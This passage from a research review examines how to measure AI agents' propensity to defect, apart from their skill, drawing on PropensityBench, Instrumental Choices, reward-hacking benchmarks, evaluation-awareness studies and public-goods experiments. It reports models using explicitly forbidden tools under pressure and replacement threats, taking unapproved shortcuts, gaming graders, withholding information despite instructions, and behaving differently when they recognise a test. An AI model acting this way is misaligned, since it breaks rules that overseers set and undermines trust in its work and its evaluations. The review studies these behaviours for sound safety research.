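If every model sees the option to defect at least 95 per cent of the time, and succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time when it tries, the product of those two rates is at least 0.90. A defection rate of 0.36 then means that the model chose to defect in 36 to 40 per cent of the cases where it saw the option. Instructed defection is a useful check, in which an experimenter tells each model to take each option in turn and discards any question on which a model fails to do so.

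Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built their propensity tests on this principle, because on an ordinary benchmark differences in ability tend to hide differences in tendency. For each of four tendencies, they produced about 250 easy multiple-choice questions with three options. Two appeal to models at opposite extremes of the tendency. The third is irrelevant or plainly worse, so a strongly biased model has no reason to pick it. A model that often picks the third option has probably misunderstood the question or is guessing. A Prisoner's Dilemma lacks this check because it has only two options.

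### A curve with two sides

To turn answers into a measurement, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues adapted item response theory, which educational testers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. Its standard curve gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the pupil's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. More ability never lowers that chance. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a pupil two units above the difficulty succeeds 88 per cent of the time, and one two units below succeeds 12 per cent of the time.

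A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so each question has a band of suitable values, from b_l to b_u, and θ is the strength of the model's tendency:

P = A σ(a(θ − b_l)) σ(a(b_u − θ)).

The first σ is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second is small when the tendency is too strong. The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also replace a with a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band. This keeps the probability near one half at the edges even when the band is narrow. If no amount of the tendency is too much, b_u goes to infinity, the second σ becomes 1, and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve.

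One of their questions offers a certain $10, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is correct. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a = 1, a model at −1 always answers correctly, a model at 1 does so 54 per cent of the time, and a model at 3 does so 4 per cent of the time. The model at 3 usually takes the certain $10, even though it may be able to work out the averages.

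A single answer gives little information about where a model falls on the scale, but several together can narrow it down. Suppose a model has to choose the pot with more money in it, and it likes red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A model that gets the first question wrong and the second right has a mild preference for red. With hundreds of questions, a computer searches for the value of θ that makes the model's pattern of answers most probable. The result depends on where the bands are, and GPT-4.1 placed them using a written scale.

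The method also needs every question to have a correct answer, and a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has none until the experimenter sets an objective. A strongly cooperative model fails if the objective is to maximize its own score and passes if the objective is to maximize the group's total, so the experimenter has to assign a band to each combination of question and objective.

### Steering the models and predicting their answers

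To test whether the measure responds when a tendency changes, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran twelve models with seven graded system prompts, from extreme bias in one direction (−3) through neutral to extreme bias in the other (+3), and also with no system prompt. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Introversion was the main exception. Only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 on it, and GPT-4o's correlation was 0.60.

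Easy questions keep a model's ability from affecting its answers, but steering the model with prompts partly undoes this, because following a prompt also takes some ability. Llama 3.2 stayed cautious even when its prompt asked for ultracrepidarianism, the habit of pronouncing on things one doesn't know. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that it either couldn't follow the prompt or resisted it.

They then tested whether propensities help predict success on six existing benchmarks that were not designed around propensities, including law-school and civil-service exams. For each model, a classifier predicted which questions the model would answer correctly. One version used ratings of the abilities each question required, and another also used ratings of the propensities it called for. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a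 randomly chosen failure.

On benchmarks left out of the classifier's training data, the extra ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average (p = 0.0068), with gains for ten of the twelve models. On new questions from benchmarks included in training, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.38). A gain of 0.019 means ranking about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. This is evidence that tendencies affect performance in unfamiliar settings, but because the added ratings described the questions, it is weaker evidence that a model's own measured score carries over to those settings.

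The other two tendencies were risk aversion and an artificial preference for red over blue, so none of the four was cooperation. The propensity battery of October 2026 is designed to fill that gap. Its 28 scales include cooperativeness (a preference for good joint outcomes), competitiveness (a preference for relative advantage) and altruism (valuing the gains of others). Cooperativeness and competitiveness are separate scales because a good team player can score high on both.

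Research on aggression should measure competitiveness on its own scale, separately from selfishness. Suppose an agent can choose between 6 points for itself and 6 for its rival, or 5 for itself and 1 for its rival. A purely selfish agent takes the first option. Only an agent that cares about being ahead gives up one point to lower its rival's score by five. Both kinds of agent would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an ordinary defection rate can't distinguish them.

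So far, though, the battery has produced no results on how cooperative any model is, only a test of how well its questions fit their scales. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with an intended band, and GPT-5.1 then assigned each question a band without seeing the intended one. The two bands matched exactly for 30.5 per cent of questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent.

### Applying pressure

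When a choice is easy, nearly every model may pick the harmless option, because developers train their models to avoid obviously harmful ones. The experimenter then has no differences between models to compare. One solution is to give the models a reason to pick the harmful option.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a task and two tools for completing it. One tool was safe, and the other was harmful and explicitly forbidden. The instructions explained what both tools did and warned of the consequences of using the forbidden one. The forbidden tool needed no inputs, so using it took almost no skill. The safe tool always failed, with an error message that attributed the failure to a system outside the model's control.

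After an opening stage with no added pressure, the model received up to twelve increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the run, the messages were about deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, or weakening oversight. The run ended when the model used the forbidden tool or the messages ran out. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which means a model copying itself or spreading its influence. Each scenario comes with all six kinds of pressure.

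Twelve models used the forbidden tool at an average rate of 18.6 per cent without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it, though the models differed greatly. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning, the average rate under pressure rose to 64.2 per cent.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
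| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |

Misunderstanding the rules can't explain much of this. When the researchers asked them directly, the models answered in more than 99 per cent of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

Comparing the first two columns doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because a run with pressure also gives the model more chances to use the forbidden tool. GPT-4o used it in 4.7 per cent of scenarios at the opening stage. If it had the same chance at each of the 13 stages, it would use the tool at some point in 1 − 0.953^13, or 46.5 per cent, of scenarios, close to the observed 46.1 per cent. The same calculation gives 39 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, only half its observed rate, so the messages or the repeated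 failures probably changed its behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4 it gives 38 per cent, three times the observed rate. The calculation assumes that all scenarios are equally tempting and all stages are independent, which is surely wrong. Measuring how much the pressure itself contributed would require a set of runs with twelve neutral reminders.

The benchmark's "dominating other agents" category, in which the model can override or remove other agents, comes close to aggression as this literature defines it. Sehwag and colleagues report high rates in this category for nearly all models. However, the other agents exist only in the scenario's description and can't retaliate.

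Sehwag and colleagues also compared the rates under pressure with each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They report a correlation of about 0.10, but describe it in one place as between capability and safety and in another as between capability and propensity, so even its sign is unclear. The sign hardly matters, because with only twelve models a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. They conclude that capability and propensity are largely decoupled, but the data don't rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

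### Cooperative skill that gives way

Shah and colleagues scored cooperative capability and propensity separately in their pilot study of civic assistants. To measure capability, they asked for a fair compromise with safeguards for everyone affected. Both Claude models scored 5 out of 5 for usefulness and for preserving dissenting views, and got the lowest score for manipulation. To measure propensity, they asked for sharp framing and brief caveats.

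Across all seven models, this request raised manipulation scores by 1.17 points and lowered scores for preserving dissent by 1.67 points, compared with a request for open advocacy. GPT-5.4's score for preserving dissent fell from 5.0 to 3.2. It recovered to 4.4 when a short system prompt reminded the model to identify the people affected and keep their concerns in view, so the drop can't have come from a lack of skill.

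The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, lost only 0.2 points under pressure, but it had less to lose because it had scored just 2.9 before any pressure. When a propensity test is too hard for a model, as this one was for Qwen 1.5B, a small drop doesn't show that the model resists pressure. The capability tasks don't settle whether it does, because Shah and colleagues ran them only on the Claude models.

The pilot relies on a Claude model as its main judge. The lower scores are also ambiguous, which is a more basic problem. A user who asks for brief caveats has changed the assignment, so a model that shortens them is following instructions. The lower scores therefore measure how readily a model lets a user's wishes override the interests of others.

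### Ordinary work with a shortcut

Rates are much lower when the setting is ordinary and nobody pressures the model. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-like computer tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions broke the rules. In one task, a team's budget was running out, and the model could ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

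The researchers changed one condition at a time, using the same seven tasks.

- In the baseline, with the official route open and the shortcut forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs.
- With the official route blocked, they took it in 37 of 210.
- Stressing that success was critical made no difference.
- Permitting the shortcut raised the rate by 6.2 percentage points, but if the permitted shortcut was also useless, the rate fell by 7.6 points from there.

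The last comparison is valuable because it varies how useful the shortcuts are without changing whether they are permitted. It suggests that the models took shortcuts partly because the shortcuts worked, and not just because they stumbled on them.

The models completed 98.9 per cent of tasks when the official route was open, so they were able to behave well. It is less clear that they were all able to take the shortcut. Some may never have found it, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that results in the blocked version also depend on a model's ability to get round the block. An instructed run, in which the experimenter tells each model to take the shortcut, would show whether the models with no violations held back from it or failed to find it.

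Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that higher stakes made no difference, but they raised the stakes only while the official route was open. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool fails from the start, even in the runs without pressure. Urgency may matter only when there is no acceptable way to finish the job, which would explain why the two results appear to conflict. Neither study tested this directly. Doing so would take a version of the office tasks with both a blocked route and higher stakes.

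### Does pressure reveal a tendency or create one?

Pressure may reveal a tendency to break rules that the model already had. It could also put the model in a different situation, which has its own rate of rule-breaking. Jiang and Tang (2026) lean towards the second view in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, where they describe pressure as a property of the agent's decision context and not of its internal state.

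If pressure reveals a single standing tendency, the models that misbehave most under pressure should also misbehave most without it. This is partly true in *PropensityBench*, where the rank correlation between the two rates is 0.64 across the twelve models. That figure is somewhat inflated because a violation at the opening stage counts towards both rates. There are also large exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash misbehave at nearly the same rate without pressure, but their rates differ by 66 percentage points with it. GPT-4o misbehaves less than o3-mini in one condition and more in the other.

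Jiang and Tang measured how often agents kept to the rules when the rules got in the way of the task. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545 while its task success rose from 0.609 to 0.690, so it looks like it traded adherence for success. Qwen3-8B's adherence fell from 0.426 to 0.322, but its success fell too. Jiang and Tang think the small model forgot rules while the stronger one found arguments for breaking them, and they conclude that reasoning ability speeds up the decline. But both models lost nearly the same proportion of their adherence (23 per cent for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for Qwen3-8B), and GPT-4o under high pressure still kept the rules better than Qwen3-8B did under low pressure. The evidence that they failed for different reasons comes mainly from GPT-4o's own ratings of the agents' written reasoning, and a more articulate model will tend to write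 more elaborate justifications.

If propensity is always relative to stated conditions, part of the dispute disappears, because neither the defection rate under pressure nor the rate without it better reflects the model's true character. The remaining practical question is which test conditions resemble those the agent will meet in use. For example, an agent that will run out of supplies once a year and one that will run out every afternoon need different forecasts of how often they will defect, even if they are copies of the same model.

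In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) give another reason to distrust a single high rate. Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves. That may show that the model has the tendency, or just that someone can push it into almost anything with enough attempts.

Adjusting the wording can also create false effects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs whatever the wording, and a researcher tries 20 wordings with 20 runs each. There is a 79 per cent chance that at least one wording will produce three or more violations, an apparent rate of 15 per cent or higher. If the researcher keeps that wording, removes a threat from it and tests again, the rate will probably drop back towards 5 per cent, and the threat will seem to have caused the violations even though it had no effect.

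### A profile instead of a number

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore measured how behaviour changed with the conditions. They built 11 workplace scenarios and varied 12 features independently, such as whether the model's goal conflicted with people's and whether anyone would review its actions. To limit false effects, they adjusted the scenarios on random combinations of these features and on randomly chosen models. They then collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models and fitted the equation

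log(odds of a violation) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where b is a baseline for the model and scenario, and each c is the shift that comes with one feature.

Odds make it easier to compare changes from different starting rates. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent and a rise from 33 to 50 per cent both roughly double the odds. In *PropensityBench*, pressure raised Qwen 3 8B's rate of using the forbidden tool by 17 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 9, but Claude's odds rose by a factor of 3.7 and Qwen's by 2.2. Claude was much less likely to use the tool in both conditions, but its odds were more sensitive to pressure.

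In the fitted results, features that would matter to a strategic agent, such as a threat to replace it, explained behaviour about as well as features with no strategic importance, such as how the prompt told it to reason. This did not change as models became more capable. The most consistent trend was that more capable models responded more strongly to a conflict of goals. Individual models varied a good deal, though, and Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident about trends across models than about effects within one.

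A profile for defection would start with the agent's baseline defection rate in a plainly described game and add the shifts in that rate when supplies run short, when the rival attacked first, when retaliation is impossible, or when the agent is assigned the group's score as its objective instead of its own. Two models with opposite profiles can have the same average defection rate, and that average also depends on how many questions of each kind the experimenter included. The equation above assumes that the shifts can be added together. If urgency matters only when the honest route is blocked, the profile needs a separate term for the combination.

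### Refusals

A model that declines to take part has neither cooperated nor defected. Shah and colleagues prove that if a test uses only an openly manipulative request and scores refusal as low risk, it can't show whether the model would behave well under a subtler request. Two models that always refuse the open request get the same perfect score, even if they would respond differently to the subtler one.

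A model that refuses once may still give in later. In *PropensityBench*, GPT-4o gave up on the task at 52 per cent of the pressure levels, more than any other model, and still used the forbidden tool in 46 per cent of scenarios. Some restraint also seems to be a response to alarming words. When the forbidden tool had a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini used it nearly four times as often, even though the warning stayed in place. A model might likewise avoid an option labelled "betray" in a game but readily choose the same option if it were labelled J.

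Leaving refusals out of the results also causes problems. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 games, defects in 20 and cooperates in 20. It defected in 20 per cent of all games, or 50 per cent of those it played, and neither figure is comparable with the defection rate of a model that never refuses. The experimenter should report the number of refusals, defections and cooperations.

### When a model recognises the test

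Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because it may leave no trace in the answer. It could also bias comparisons between models of different sizes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites 2025 work by Chaudhary and colleagues in which awareness appeared to grow with model size. The paper also describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

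Researchers still disagree about how much this recognition changes behaviour. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem altered the internal signals that represent test awareness and found that models' compliance with harmful requests also changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when they state that they are being tested.

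Both findings could be right, and Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) help explain how in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They found 5,000 neurons that behave differently when a model writes about being tested, and fixed them at the values they usually take for other text. Across several models and sets of harmful requests, between 12.6 and 51.8 per cent of answers mentioned a test before the change, and at most 1.4 per cent did afterwards. In QwQ-32B, the model they studied most closely, refusals also fell, even among answers that would not have mentioned a test anyway.

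The written remarks about testing accounted for only 4 to 10 per cent of that fall in refusals. A more direct cause was that the same neurons also feed into the model's internal signal for refusing. When Feng and colleagues protected that signal, about half of the lost refusals came back. The rest of the fall may reflect awareness that the model never put into words. Suppressing awareness may therefore make behaviour worse partly by switching off refusal itself, so studies that use this method probably overstate how much the model was behaving well because it was being tested.

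Searching transcripts for remarks about being tested can't rule out that a model was aware of the test. Heidari and colleagues could tell test prompts from ordinary ones from the internal activity of each of the six models they examined, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The internal signal and the written remarks were hardly related across prompts, with rank correlations no higher than 0.19. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear remarks about testing in 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, and note that they don't know how often models were aware of a test without saying so.

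In tests of harmful requests, awareness of being tested usually makes a model look safer. In a social dilemma, it could make the model more or less cooperative. A model that recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma may take it for a test of character and cooperate, or for a test of game theory and defect, which is the textbook answer.

An experimenter can estimate the effect of test awareness by running the same payoffs twice, once as an obvious game and once inside a realistic task. Suppose a small model defects 20 per cent of the time in both, while a large one defects 10 per cent of the time in the obvious game and 25 per cent in the realistic task. Judged on the obvious game alone, the large model would seem half as inclined to defect as the small one. But the realistic task may also make the payoffs harder to work out, so the experimenter would have to check that both models understand them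 before attributing the difference to awareness.

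## Experiments that hold skill fixed

Economists had to solve a similar problem with human players. In a public goods game, each person earns the most by free-riding, yet people usually contribute about half their money in the first round and less as the game goes on. They may be generous, or they may not have realised that free-riding pays. Since the selfish choice is to contribute nothing, a confused player can only err by contributing too much, which looks like cooperation.

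### Kindness or confusion

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, separated these explanations by taking away the reasons for kindness. Players in groups of five received 60 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token that a player kept was worth one cent to that player, and a token in the common pot was worth half a cent to each of the five. Andreoni reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build up a reputation. Forty students played under each of three conditions:

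- In the ordinary game, players received the money they earned.
- With pay by rank, they played the same game, but the highest earner in each group received 95 cents, the next 87, and so on down to 65.
- With rank information only, they learned their rank but received the money they earned.

Free-riding is the best strategy in all three conditions. But when pay depends on rank, each group of five shares $4.00 whatever its members do, so cooperating can't make the group better off. Andreoni therefore attributed contributions in that condition to confusion. He included the condition with rank information to check whether learning one's rank changes behaviour by itself.

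Players contributed 44.1 per cent of their tokens in the ordinary game, 22.8 per cent with rank information and 12.6 per cent with pay by rank. Andreoni's main measure was the share of players who contributed anything, which was about 57 per cent with rank information and 26 per cent with pay by rank. Those two conditions differed only in how players were paid, so the gap between them is an estimate of kindness. Averaged over the rounds, 43 per cent of cooperative moves in the ordinary game came from kindness and 33 per cent from confusion, and 23 per cent could have been either. If one counts tokens instead of contributors, the same subtraction attributes 23 per cent to kindness and 28 per cent to confusion, and leaves nearly half unexplained.

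Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, had 32 students each play with three computer players instead of other people. The students knew their partners were computers and saw the computers' total contribution before deciding their own. A contribution could therefore benefit only the experimenters, who had to pay out less. Another 20 students played in ordinary groups of four. People contributed 28.6 per cent of their tokens with computer partners and 52.8 per cent with human ones, so Houser and Kurzban attributed 54 per cent (28.6/52.8) of ordinary contributions to confusion.

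The two studies agree fairly well, although paying players by rank probably overstates how confused people are in an ordinary game, and using computer partners probably understates it. Pay by rank complicates the rules, which could confuse people further, and it counts any remaining altruism as confusion. One player, for example, understood the game but gave everything away in the later rounds to "give others a chance". Computer partners make the incentives easier to see than they are in an ordinary game.

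Andreoni disagrees with Houser and Kurzban about why cooperation declines. Andreoni found that confusion fell quickly over the first five rounds while total cooperation held fairly steady. He suggested that people who understood the game were kind at first, then gave up because others weren't. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell from 46 to 14 per cent of tokens with computer partners, but only from 62 to 51 per cent with human ones. They concluded that people learning the incentives could account for the whole decline. Subtracting the computer figures from the human ones gives the contributions from social motives, which rose from 16 to 37 per cent. Their groups stayed together for all ten rounds, though, which gave cooperative players more chance to encourage one another.

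Confusion of this kind could make larger AI agents look more selfish than small ones when they are not. Suppose a small agent contributes half its tokens, and half of those contributions are mistakes. A larger agent that is just as kind but makes no mistakes will contribute only a quarter of its tokens. Experimenters can easily adapt the computer-partner control by telling a language model that the other players are fixed scripts with nothing to gain. The comparison is less clean than with people, because a model's usual partners are also programs, and the model may already treat them as having nothing to gain.

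### Automating half of an exchange

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut separate willingness from skill by taking over part of each agent's work. Ten copies of one language model play for 20 rounds. They start with different shares of 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes, free of charge. A public directory lists who holds what. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits. It earns nothing for sending a piece, but loses nothing either, since it keeps a copy. All the agents are instructed to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

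An agent gains nothing by withholding a piece, so this setup is not a social dilemma. An agent that withholds is failing to follow a cooperative instruction rather than defecting in the usual sense. The lack of temptation is useful because the payoffs can't justify a failure to share.

An agent can request what it needs in one round and submit in the next, so 20 rounds allow ten cycles. Ten agents with two tasks each can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A scripted team that always asked, shared and submitted finished 204, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling. They then ran each model in two further conditions:

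- With requests automated, the system asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf. The model decides whether to answer and when to submit.
- With replies automated, the system truthfully answers every request. The model decides what to ask for and when to submit.

In a separate experiment, the sender received a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared. The table gives results for five of the eight models, as percentages of the ceiling.

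| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Replies automated | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 49.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 7.0 |

The two conditions differed most for o3. It nearly reached the maximum output when its requests were sure to succeed, so it could evidently work out what it needed, ask for it and submit the result. When it had to answer other agents' requests, its output stayed as low as at baseline. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both conditions, which suggests a lack of skill. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared readily when asked and lost more output through their own requests and submissions.

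The bonus nearly tripled o3's output and made almost no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The payment can't have given o3 the ability to share, which is further evidence that it had been holding back. But an explicit protocol (ask for everything, send when asked, submit at once) also raised o3's output by 83 per cent without a bonus. Yadav and colleagues present the protocol as a remedy for incompetence and the bonus as one for unwillingness. Yet GPT-5-mini, which they class as unwilling, gained more from the protocol (99 per cent) than from the bonus (75 per cent). Some models may have failed to share because they hadn't inferred that an order to cooperate means answering every request.

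The written reasoning supports the diagnosis of unwillingness for o3 but not for o3-mini. Each model had to write its complete strategy in a field called "private thoughts" every turn. A search for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting oneself first matched 39.3 per cent of o3's entries, 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's, and none from Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The runs behind this analysis may not be comparable with the baseline, since o3-mini finished 27.2 tasks per run in them, compared with 102.8 in the main results.

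One of o3's entries suggests it thought that sharing a piece of information meant losing it. It planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". In the prompt that Yadav and colleagues printed, agents are told to "transfer" information but not that the sender keeps a copy, though an attentive agent could notice that pieces it had sent were still on its list. If so, o3 believed it was in a real dilemma, and its withholding is evidence of how it acts in one. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would test this.

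The prompt also showed a board listing every agent's revenue, which may have made the task look like a contest. When the researchers hid the board, along with public notices and the agent's earlier thoughts, o3-mini's output rose by 29 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15 per cent.

### More than one change at a time

When requests were automated, o3-mini's output fell from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent of the ceiling, which should not happen if automation only removed mistakes in asking. The model answered 76.5 per cent of requests, down from 94.6, and submitted 60.7 per cent of the tasks that were ready, down from 95.4. Reluctance to share does not explain the drop in submissions, because an agent that dislikes sharing still has every reason to submit its own finished work. Total messages rose from roughly 450 to 820 per run, so o3-mini may have lost track. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, by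 half, even though it answered a larger share of requests than before.

Multiplying the two automated results gives another check. If one measured willingness and the other skill, their product should be close to the baseline, because a defection rate is the product of the two. For o3 the product is 0.152 × 0.949 = 0.14, close to the baseline of 0.17. For o3-mini it is 0.16, far below the baseline of 0.50. The automated conditions are therefore better understood as two new situations than as measurements of two components of the original one.

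Total output also exaggerates differences in willingness, because a task needs four pieces. If each piece arrives with probability 0.6, all four arrive 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴), compared with 81 per cent if the probability is 0.95. This calculation underestimates how often tasks are finished, since an agent can repeat an unanswered request in the next round. With requests automated, o3 finished 15 per cent of the possible tasks but answered 62 per cent of the requests, so it was much more helpful than its output suggests.

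A cleaner test would give each model the same small number of requests from scripted partners and count its replies. The experimenter would then repeat the test with an instruction to answer every request. If o3 answered 62 per cent of requests without the instruction and 98 per cent with it, most of its shortfall would be a matter of choice. If it still answered only 62 per cent, the researchers would have to look for a problem with attention, comprehension or formatting.

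Yadav and colleagues also report that capability doesn't predict cooperation. The correlation between the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and their baseline output was 0.16. With eight models, that is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Baseline output also depends on skill at requesting and submitting, so it is a poor measure of cooperation alone. The evidence that o3 withheld information despite its instructions is much stronger than the evidence for any general relationship between capability and cooperation.

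### Crossing size with difficulty

A capacity-controlled ablation changes an agent's size or the skill a strategy needs, and holds everything else fixed. In a game like Gathering, the most informative ablation would vary both, by training small and large networks on a hard and an easy version of the game. In the hard version, the agent has to line up with a moving rival and hit it. In the easy version, it presses one button to remove the nearest rival from play.

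The small agent in the earlier invented example sees 90 per cent of its chances to attack, attacks on half of those and hits one time in five. A large agent could attack successfully four times as often in the hard version either because it has better aim and the same inclination to attack, or because it has somewhat better aim and a stronger inclination.

| Agent | Chooses to attack | Hits in the hard version | Observed rate, hard | Observed rate, one button |
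|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Large, equally inclined | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Large, more inclined | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The button makes every attack succeed, so the rate depends only on whether an agent notices the chance to attack and chooses to take it. If the large and small agents are equally inclined to attack, both have a rate of 0.45, and the whole difference in the hard version came from differences in aim. If the large agent is more inclined, a gap remains.

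The experimenter should compare ratios here because the factors multiply. The ratio between the more inclined large agent and the small one falls from 4 in one version to 1.6 in the other, so better aim accounted for a factor of 2.5 and stronger inclination for a factor of 1.6. The difference between the agents is 0.27 in both versions, which could wrongly suggest that difficulty is irrelevant.

These figures assume that the button doesn't change the agents' choices, which is doubtful for agents that learn from reward. Suppose again that an attack uses 1 point of food and a hit gains 4. A sure hit then nets 3 points, so agents of both sizes may learn to attack at nearly every chance. Both easy cells would then be about 0.9, and the experiment would miss a real difference in inclination at lower odds.

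One solution is a button that works only some of the time. The experimenter can set its success rate below and above the break-even point of 25 per cent, such as at 10, 20, 30 and 50 per cent, and train both sizes of network at each setting. Success then depends on chance instead of aim, with the same odds for every agent. The results would give a propensity curve for each size, showing how often it presses the button at each success rate. If the large network's curve is higher, better aim can't be the reason.

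A button is also easier to notice than a chance to line up a shot. Suppose the small agent overlooks three-quarters of its chances to attack in the hard version and hardly any in the easy one. The gap between the agents might then close mainly because the small agent notices more chances, rather than because it no longer has to aim. That would still be evidence against the large agent being more inclined to attack, but it wouldn't show whether the original gap came from differences in noticing or in aim. To separate the two, both versions could display the same signal whenever an attack is possible.

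### When the honest option gets harder

The difficulty of the peaceful alternative matters too, as recent work on reward hacking shows. In reward hacking, an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 language models office-like and programming tasks with shortcuts available, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and misleading extra material, but the same shortcuts. All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions, with the rate rising from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0.9 to 4.1 per cent for GPT-4o. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) similarly reports that most of five models cheated more as Wordle and two puzzles became harder.

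Longer tasks also give agents more chances to cheat. A typical honest solution took 12 tool calls in Thaman's standard versions and 23 in the hard ones. o3's cheating rate rose proportionally less than that, so o3 may not have become any more likely to cheat at each step. GPT-4o's rate more than quadrupled, which is hard to explain by the extra steps alone.

In the gathering game, a large agent may collect food so well that it has little need to attack, while a small one does badly without attacking. The small agent would then have a stronger incentive to attack when attacking is easy. Before interpreting the two-by-two experiment, a researcher should therefore measure how much food each agent collects when attacks are impossible.

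In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) came closest to this kind of ablation, again with reward hacking. They trained networks from scratch with nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments, and varied the number of parameters by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In one environment, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Smaller networks merged the cars normally, but larger ones stopped them on the slip road, which kept the main road fast while raising the average journey time. Both sizes learned from the same reward, so the larger networks had not been given a more harmful objective.

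Greater skill didn't always lead to worse conduct. When Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in an Atari shooting game for surviving while firing as little as possible, larger networks steered better and fired less. The researchers also varied the precision of the agents' actions, the quality of their observations and the length of their training, each separately. Varying these factors in combination with network size would show whether, for example, more precise controls help small networks find the same strategies as large ones.

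In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) gave models of different sizes more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, such as grammar and reasoning by analogy. The less demanding tests improved performance most for models with fewer parameters and less training data. If the same is true of defection, a complicated game will make small models look less capable than they are and large models look unusually aggressive.

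### Training the skill first

An experimenter can also teach every agent to attack before giving it a choice. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, used this kind of sequence for a different purpose. They trained one policy to maximise both players' total reward and another to maximise only its own. The agent then switched between the two policies according to a fixed rule. It estimated how much its partner had gained by defecting, and once that total passed a threshold, it defected for long enough to cancel the gain. If a partner gained 2 points by defecting and lost 1 for each turn without cooperation, three turns of defection would more than cancel the gain.

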